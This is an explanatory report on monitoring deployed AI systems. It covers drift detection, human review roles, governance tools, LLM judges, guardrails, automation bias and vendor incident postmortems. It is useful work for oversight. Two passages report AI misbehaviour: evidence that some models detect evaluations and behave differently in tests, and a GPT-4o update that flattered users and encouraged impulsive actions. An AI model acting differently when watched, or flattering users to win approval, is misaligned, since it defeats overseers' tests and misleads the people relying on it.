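# Human Review and Automated Governance Tools for Monitoring AI Systems After Deployment

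## What does it mean to monitor an AI system after deployment?

Monitoring an AI system after deployment means measuring how it behaves once an organisation relies on it for real work, such as marking possible bleeding on head scans or answering a bank's customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), counts any type of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in operation. Measurement does not prevent harm unless someone acts on the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring combined with intervention, in which people watch the system's operation and output and, when they find a risk, correct an output, halt the process or have the system retrained.

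### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

Tests before release use previously collected cases, which can differ from the cases a system receives afterwards. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model trained on people's financial behaviour before the COVID pandemic. Its scores may remain consistent with its training but fit the economy after the pandemic badly. The example illustrates drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs, that can make the system less accurate. Applicants' incomes and debts may shift, and a given level of savings may also predict repayment less well than before. Software can look for changes in the inputs by comparing new ones with old ones, but a change in how savings relate to repayment shows only when borrowers repay or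 default.

Users also change after deployment. Participants in NIST's workshops wanted to know who was actually using a system, because a tool used by doctors carries different stakes from one used by children. They also asked how to record changes in people's behaviour as they get used to a system. For example, staff who check every output in the first month may only glance at outputs by the sixth. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking or to miss what the automation did not flag.

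An AI system's behaviour can also change for reasons outside the organisation that uses it. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, are often different bodies. For example, a hospital may run a decision-support tool built on another company's model. TRENDS Research points out that updates and configuration changes can alter such a system's behaviour in ways the deployer does not immediately see. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check each new feature against their policies before it went live.

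A test on 2,000 cases will most likely contain no example of something that happens once in 10,000, but a system that handles 10,000 cases a day will encounter it about once a day. Generative systems are also harder to test because the same input can produce different outputs, so one correct answer does not guarantee the next. Rao and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

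### What there is to measure

Identifying an error requires ground truth, the correct answer against which an output is judged. Ground truth often arrives late. For example, software may pass a scan as clear before a later scan confirms a bleed. Sometimes it never arrives, as when a bank refuses a loan and does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Two rates describe how well a reviewer or a tool finds errors. The catch rate is the share of real errors that it detects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases that it wrongly marks as errors. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loan decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and a tool flags 40 of the 50 for attention. Its catch rate is 80%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 sound decisions, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Even with this low rate, 95 of the 135 flagged decisions are sound, so a person reviewing the flags spends about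 70% of the effort on sound decisions. Both rates depend on ground truth, without which the bank cannot tell how many errors the tool missed.

An organisation might track more than accuracy. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers.

| Category | Question | Example of what to measure |
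|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether a model has become stale |
| Operational | Does it keep up consistent service across its infrastructure? | Speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | How well people and the system work together over time |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Weak points open to attack |
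| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant laws, standards and directives? | Use that breaks an acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others |

The NIST report acknowledges that the categories overlap. Human factors received more attention in the workshops than in the literature, while security received more in the literature. Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of both.

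The report's main finding is that participants saw a lack of standards and trusted guidance on methods. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Some asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring products on the market. Others wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds", meaning limits beyond which a change in a measure should trigger a review or a correction. High-quality ground truth was also scarce, and there is often no reliable reference for a large language model's free-text answers.

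This qualitative evidence records what invited practitioners and published authors think is lacking, but it can't be used to estimate how many organisations monitor badly for that reason. The workshops are more than a year old, and the literature review stopped at June 2025. However, TRENDS Research came to a similar view in April 2026. It said that there was still no internationally agreed standard for evaluating AI systems after deployment, and that the international standard for AI management systems requires monitoring but does not specify the technical methods.

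### Three roles for people

People can check an AI system's work at three times. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before the system's output takes effect, as when a loan officer signs each refusal. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a safety operator follows warehouse robots on a dashboard. In after-the-fact review, a person checks some of the outputs or decisions after they have taken effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes an example in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers.

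A human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in what happens when the person is away. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. They compare the human on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise keeps running. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more increment, but a lack of response prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

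Baum and Laux classify periodic log review as a slow form of human-on-the-loop oversight. It is worth treating separately, because the reviewer sees each decision too late to stop it and can only repair the damage or change how the system handles later cases. The distinction depends on whether the reviewer can still stop the decision, not on how much time has passed. If a batch of decisions is held overnight for a check before release, for example, the reviewer can still stop any of them.

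One person may hold several roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes because they have to confirm each one. The driver is on the loop for routing because the car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. Describing a whole system as having a human in the loop is therefore of little use without specifying which decision is meant.

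### One phrase for all of them

Usage is much looser than these definitions. Baum and Laux found that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute's journal editorial, *Humans in the loop*, uses the phrase to cover oversight, intervention and collaboration together. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses it for real-time feedback that guides or corrects a system's outputs, which is closer to watching than to approving. It defines "on the loop" by the system's low risk instead of by when the check happens. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies both terms to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to governance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "in the loop" only for approval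 of each decision, and places a person who reviews aggregate performance "over the loop", where individual harm becomes visible late.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. With AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a sequence of actions, the same user now has all three roles.

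Whether a person approves decisions before they take effect or reviews them afterward matters first to the people affected by errors. An officer who must approve a loan refusal can stop a wrong one, but a reviewer who finds it a month later cannot undo the delay. Approval also takes more staff time, because someone must check every case rather than only a sample. The distinction matters in EU law too. Baum and Laux interpret the General Data Protection Regulation as requiring a person to take part in the decision, and the AI Act as requiring a capable overseer outside it.

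In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think the vagueness of "human in the loop" serves a purpose. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, with no expectation that they will act, while in engineering a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A supplier that uses the phrase can therefore reassure people that someone controls the system when that person only receives information. They call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and suspect it wherever a person has no evident effect on the decisions. The paper makes an argument about language and does not measure how often organisations do this. It proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out.

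Prior approval is not always the safest arrangement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every item without judgement is in the loop but provides no real oversight, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared watcher with the power to step in may protect people better. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) similarly states that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation, and that high-risk uses need more formal and robust processes than low-risk ones. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop as confidence grew. A company could make this move without changing the wording of its policy, even though the system would then be able to act while nobody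 is watching.

### Three kinds of software

Software for this work comes in three broad kinds, although one product may combine them. A governance platform keeps a register of an organisation's AI systems, with their owners, rules, reviews and evidence, and often includes monitoring. An observability tool records a live system's inputs, outputs and steps and computes measures from them. A guardrail is an automatic check that blocks or alters an input, output or action while the system runs. At a bank with a customer chatbot, the platform would show who is responsible for the chatbot and when someone last reviewed it. The observability tool would store the conversations and plot measures such as the share of customers who ask for a human. The guardrail would stop a reply that contains another customer's account number.

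Wilson and colleagues' distinction between information and control applies here too. Of the three, only the guardrail acts on the case at hand, and it does so before the output takes effect, much as a human approver does. A chart from an observability tool helps only if someone responds to it, and participants in NIST's workshops complained that it was unclear what should happen after a tool detected an anomaly. They also asked how to combine human labelling with an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the outputs of another AI system.

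### People, tools and the mix

Monitoring can be done by human reviewers alone (people-only), by software alone (tool-only), or by both under a stated division of work (mixed). NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary page for AI 800-4, lists how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among its open questions.

Monitoring done purely by people is hard to find. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that came close. Participants received printed student answers, a sample solution and the marks that an AI system had awarded. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants asked for, among other things, insight into what the AI system could do and how it reached its marks. In ordinary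 work, some of that support is already there. The tutors who review students' chats, for instance, depend on software to record them.

Monitoring that uses only tools still involves people indirectly. A tool that flags suspicious cases needs a threshold, which someone has to choose. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so that person must judge how many wasted checks a caught error is worth. A hospital example from Gaube and colleagues shows how closely human review and automated tools can be connected. AI software marks suspect regions on a head scan, and a radiologist decides what to do. Separate oversight software records the diagnoses and flags possible mistakes, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift.

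If reviewers see only what the tool has flagged, they cannot catch more errors than the tool does. In the loan example, flawless reviewers would still find at most 40 of the 50 errors. The tool can also influence how reviewers judge the cases they see. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care and has come to perceive danger in the system's terms, even when overriding it. That clinician is no longer a fully independent check. They suggest placing another overseer outside the daily work, at the level where the organisation reviews overall patterns or compliance, and designing the system to bring out disagreements between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark.

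## What can governance software detect, and what does it miss?

Software can detect a change in almost anything it records, such as the incomes of loan applicants or the length of a chatbot's replies. Detecting that an AI system's decisions have become worse is much harder, because most measures available on the day of a decision are proxies for accuracy that do not use ground truth. These proxies sometimes change when accuracy does not, or stay the same when it does.

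### From a loan application to a stored record

In this example, a bank's credit-scoring model refuses a low-income applicant. The table follows the application through the software.

| Step | What happens | Software that usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The tool stores the applicant's income and debts, the score, the refusal, the time and the model's version | Observability tool |
| Computed measures | Overnight, the tool adds the application to the week's total and works out the share of applicants in each income band | Observability tool |
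| Threshold | The tool compares the change in those shares with a limit that the bank has chosen | Observability tool |
| Flag | The change exceeds the limit, so the tool marks the income measure for attention | Observability tool |
| Ticket | A task opens for the person who owns the model | Ticketing system, through a connector |
| Stored evidence | The platform files the owner's findings, decision and sign-off under the model's entry in the register | Governance platform |

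The division in the last column is not strict. TechTarget's *The best AI governance tools and platforms in 2026* describes platforms that connect to observability, security and ticketing products, but it also lists production monitoring as a core platform capability, so some platforms do the earlier steps themselves. Observability vendors have also added governance features, but these handle policy and compliance work in less depth. IT-Online reports that the analyst firm Gartner advises companies to track fairness, drift and data quality continuously for every model in production.

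The software in this example flags the income measure, not the applicant. Nothing marks the Tuesday refusal as wrong, and nobody looks at it again unless the model's owner decides to reopen individual cases. The owner's next step depends on rules the bank wrote beforehand. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which discusses laboratories that use AI to read tissue samples, recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. Crossing one should lead to an investigation, an escalation, a supervised update or, when safety is at risk, a temporary suspension. Retraining should wait until someone has found the cause.

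A platform cannot detect a fault that does not show up in the measures it receives, no matter how complete its records are. TechTarget chose the eight platforms in its comparison for their relevance to large companies, their breadth and their integration options. These criteria help a buyer judge whether a product will fit existing systems, but not what share of errors it would catch. Tests of the underlying measures provide better evidence of that share.

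### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift, especially in credit scoring. The tool divides a variable into bins, then compares the share of cases in each bin during a baseline period with the share in live use:

PSI = sum over bins of (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share / baseline share)

Suppose the bank set its four income bands so that each held 25% of applicants in the baseline period, and the bands now hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

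| Income band | Baseline | Live | Difference | ln(live / baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |

The products add up to about 0.13. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another.

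By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and 0.25 or more means a significant change that requires action. The bank's 0.13 is therefore a moderate change. But Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the PSI that chance alone produces depends on the number of bins and cases.

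A calibrated test accounts for the sample sizes and the number of bins. With n cases in the baseline and m in live use, the tool multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With four bins and no real drift, the result exceeds 7.8 only about 5% of the time. If the bank has 100 applications in each period, the multiplier is 50 and the result is 6.6, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each period, the same PSI gives a result of 66, which chance can't plausibly explain, but the customary bands treat both cases the same way.

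Ba cites earlier work showing that the index also depends on the number of bins and their boundaries, and that with a single bin it is always zero, even if the data have changed. If a bin is empty in one period, the logarithm in the index is undefined. When some categories are small, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that still works with empty bins.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often such tools raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The experiment drew a batch of cases each day for 30 simulated days from the same census-based dataset used as the baseline, so every alarm was false. With a PSI cut-off of 0.2 and 10 bins, 50 cases a day produced an alarm on all 30 days. The number of false alarms fell to about 12 at 150 cases a day, fewer than two at 200, and none at 300 or more. Ba's formula explains most of this, because it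 shows that chance alone produces an average PSI of around 0.18 with 10 bins and 50 cases.

Other detectors did better on small batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions without binning them, raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size, and it detected up to 90% of drift days when Singh shifted the ages in the data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also rarely raised a false alarm, but with its default settings it detected almost none of the drift. Evidence from one dataset with artificial shifts can't rank these methods for every use. The paper attributes a large drop in false alarms to a stricter threshold, known as a Bonferroni correction, but its appendix gives identical counts with and without the correction.

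A tool that watches 20 independent variables, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, will raise at least one false alarm on about 64% of days. A correction that divides the 5% by the number of variables removes most of these alarms but makes small, real changes harder to detect.

### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

An AI system may keep working as well as before even when drift is real. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. An AI model checked each image for 14 findings. Software compared samples of 500 images, and the model's outputs for them, with samples from earlier months. When COVID-19 patients began to arrive in 2020, the software raised an alarm after a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly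 changed. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has a condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking.

The alarm went off even though the model's average accuracy had held steady. Kore and colleagues still consider it useful, because a hospital can use it to decide when to pay for a new check against expert diagnoses. The average could not show how well the model handled COVID-19, which was not among the 14 findings it covered. It also hid some variation. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more.

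Detection depended heavily on the number of images. The researchers replaced a growing share of the new sample with male patients to see when the software would detect the change. With 500 images, it missed the change even when they had replaced half the sample, but with 4,000 it detected the change at 40%. A large radiology provider might take days to collect that many X-rays, but a small one might take months.

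*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an alarm means harm, using two monitors on public chest X-ray models. One monitor followed the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an image before deciding. The other followed the model's outputs. The researchers altered the internal numbers only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these harmless tests, and the output monitor in none.

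They also changed the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%, although some of the changes made the models' probabilities match the true results more closely. On unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in 3% to 7% of tests.

In another experiment, the researchers directly shifted the outputs of two other models. The four larger shifts made the predictions worse and set off the output monitor every time, but the internal monitor missed all of them. A hospital using only the internal monitor would have received alarms for harmless changes but none for these harmful ones. The changes were artificial, and the two main models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance. The other two models met their own, lower requirement, which makes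 it less likely that poor models explain the result.

Other work also finds only a loose link between drift and harm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) followed a chest X-ray model in Massachusetts around the start of the pandemic and reports that performance became more variable but did not fall for every finding, and improved for some. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that a shift in the data need not significantly degrade performance. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), engineers use input drift as a proxy for performance loss, despite the weak correlation between the two, because they lack up-to-date ground truth.

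### Losses that the usual measures show late

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to wait for the correct answers and count the errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry writing, found that this is the main way to monitor performance. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) shows how long the wait can be. The study followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

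| System | Typical wait for the correct answer | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month six | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of sudden deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

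Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the problem. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. In the first six months, the deterioration system's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The system still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but its percentages had become less reliable. This matters on a ward that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, and a dashboard that showed only AUROC would have given little warning of it.

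Monitoring patients' demographics would have given little warning either, because demographic changes had almost no association with the deterioration system's loss of calibration (a standardised coefficient of −0.05, where zero means no association). Missing inputs had a much stronger association (−0.42), as did late data (−0.35). Pending laboratory results and unfinished notes left the model with less information. Software can count missing and late inputs at the moment of each prediction, without ground truth, so these simple checks may be more useful to a hospital than a sophisticated drift test. Kopanitsa's single-author study covers anonymised systems in one organisation and reports associations, so it does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

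The rate at which drift measures miss real losses depends on what the software compares, how many cases it has and what kind of fault occurs, so these studies do not establish a general rate.

### Errors that fall on one group

An overall error rate can also hide a problem that affects only some people. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, one participant described a model that performed very well on one group but failed when the team tried it on other subgroups. Software can look for this by computing each group's error rate and flagging gaps above a set size.

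When the mix of people using a system changes, an unchanged gap in error rates between groups can do more harm. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a triage tool every month on 90 men and 10 women, because its patients once had those proportions. Suppose the tool errs on 8% of men and 20% of women. The overall error rate is then 9.2%. If the proportions reverse, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check will still show about 9%. In this case, a measure of input drift can alert the hospital that its sample no longer resembles its patients.

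Small groups are difficult to monitor. If a group has 50 cases and a true error rate of 10%, chance alone can put the observed rate anywhere from about 2% to 18%. A tight threshold on the gap in error rates between groups would therefore raise many false alarms, and a loose one would miss real differences. Drift detectors can also be more sensitive to changes in some groups than in others. In the Ontario study, the software detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The hospital group did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not test for drift in either. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding the subgroups that have lost the most accuracy and tests it in simulations and two real cases.

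### Software that grades software

When true outcomes arrive late, a second model can estimate how often the first one is wrong. Badea and colleagues trained one to predict the errors of each of their two main X-ray models. These predictors explained only about 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images, although the researchers warn that their simple version is not a fair test of the approach. *Suitability Filter* (2025) reports much better results. It combines several signals from a model's behaviour on new, unlabelled cases and tests statistically whether accuracy has fallen. Its creators found it practical across 29,000 experiments, and on one benchmark it detected every loss of accuracy greater than 3%. However, the method addresses changes in the inputs, so before borrowers default, it cannot detect a change in how savings relate to repayment.

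An observability tool can use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade a chatbot's answers. The tool sends the judge a customer's question, the chatbot's answer and written criteria, sometimes with a reference answer. The judge returns a score or a pass or fail, which the tool stores and averages like any other measure. An LLM judge can grade thousands of free-text answers a day, but it is also an AI system, and its grades can be wrong.

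Someone therefore has to compare the judge with experts on the same answers, and the rate of agreement alone can mislead. Suppose experts find 50 bad answers among 1,000. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. A second judge fails 30 of the 50 bad answers and wrongly fails 20 good ones. Its agreement is only 96%, but its catch rate is 60%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, separates the two judges better. It is 0 for the first and about 0.58 for the second. A vendor's claim that its judge agrees with experts 95% of the time is of little use without the catch rate and the share of bad answers in the test.

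A judge that does well on one task may not do well on another. Checking whether a reply quotes the right opening hours is easier than checking whether a summary of a medical record leaves out something important, which two doctors may disagree about. If the judge's provider updates the underlying model, the average score may also rise or fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. An organisation can guard against this by keeping a set of expert-graded answers and running the judge on it after every update. It can also use the set to check whether the judge favours long or confident answers over correct ones.

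### Guardrails

A guardrail may search a reply for a pattern, such as digits formatted like an account number, or use a small model to classify the reply as acceptable or not. Like any detector, it has a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, but a false alarm does more harm than wasting a reviewer's time, because a customer loses a correct answer.

The pattern search blocks an account number but not a polite reply that quotes the wrong interest rate. The guardrail's log can give false comfort because it lists only the replies that were blocked. To estimate how many faults got through, someone has to sample the replies that passed. According to TechTarget, inventories and audit evidence are relatively mature across the market, while controls that act during use are developing quickly and vary more between vendors. Guardrails that check an agent's actions raise further problems, which a later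 section covers.

### Two faults that people noticed

OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply AI models to many other organisations, have each published an account of a fault that their automated measures missed. The companies chose which incidents to explain, so the accounts show how such a failure can happen but not how often it does.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release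 process, and it decided to launch based on the positive results.

OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

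The measures looked good partly because OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a new training signal for the update and as one of the measures in the A/B test. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings helped make the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the test was poorly suited to detecting this fault. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and has committed to blocking a launch based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

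Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour two days later. Two other bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard the most probable next word.

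Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and deployed a fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault would also have been hard to see in an average. When 0.8% of requests were affected, a drop in their success rate from 90% to 60% would have lowered the overall rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

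Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users received poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Users' complaints did not reveal a cause, because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms and Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

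A business that used Claude in its own service would not have found these bugs by measuring input drift, because its customers were asking the same questions as before. A check for unexpected characters in the outputs could have caught one of the bugs, and Anthropic has added such a test to its release process. Anthropic also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, and it asked users to keep reporting poor answers.

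## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Users of ChatGPT and Claude noticed faults that the companies' automated measures had missed. Reviewers in banks and hospitals have a harder job because they must find individual wrong outputs among many correct ones, day after day. In experiments, professionals who receive wrong AI advice often adopt it. The rate varies widely with the task, their experience and how convincing the advice looks.

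### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and steps in once the evidence is strong enough. For this to work, the cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them, understand them, and be able and willing to act. The table applies these ideas to a loan officer who must approve each refusal an AI system proposes.

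| What the officer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the applicant's score but not the payslips behind it |
| Competence | The officer sees the payslips but does not know that the system misreads irregular income |
| Time | The payslips are on page nine of the file, and the officer has one minute |
| Authority | Only a regional manager can change the system's decision |
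| A reason to act | The officer's bonus depends on the number of cases closed, and every override needs a written justification |

The framework builds on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, which Faas and colleagues summarise. Under this framework, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough to see that it needs changing), self-control (they are in a fit state to do the work) and fitting intentions (they want to do it properly). Strength in one condition cannot make up for the absence of another, so an expert who spots an error but has no authority to correct it is not an effective overseer.

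Adding a second reviewer does not always help. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk of diffused responsibility, in which each leaves the checking to the other.

Reviewers' competence matters a great deal in some tasks. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with radiology residents, reports that more advanced training strongly protected them against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09, where 1 would mean no effect). The sample was small, and the paper calls for larger studies to confirm the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who hand a task to AI get less practice at it, so they may gradually lose the skill they need to check the AI's work.

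### How reviewers come to miss errors

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced automation bias to how people allocate attention. Checking an output takes effort, and reviewers have other things to do. After a long run of correct outputs, it seems reasonable to spend less effort on each, so the next wrong output gets as little scrutiny as the correct ones before it.

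The harder an AI output is to verify, the more people defer to it, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Language models may make this worse because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Reviewers can also lose vigilance. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain their attention. Rare errors make this harder. If a system errs once in 200 cases and a reviewer checks 100 cases a day, they will encounter an error about once every two days. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time and may never hear about the errors they missed. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch.

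Reviewers with too many cases miss errors even when they are alert and sceptical. Suppose a reviewer must clear 400 cases in a seven-hour day, and reading each one properly takes three minutes. They have time to read 140 and must accept the AI's output on the other 260 without a proper check. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly. An AI agent that repeatedly asks its user for approval creates a similar load, which a later section covers.

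These causes call for different remedies. More staff would relieve an overloaded reviewer, but would do little for one who has stopped expecting errors.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

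Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice as large.

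Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Other studies address that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that visual explanations of the model's predictions did not eliminate the effect.

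Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
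|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

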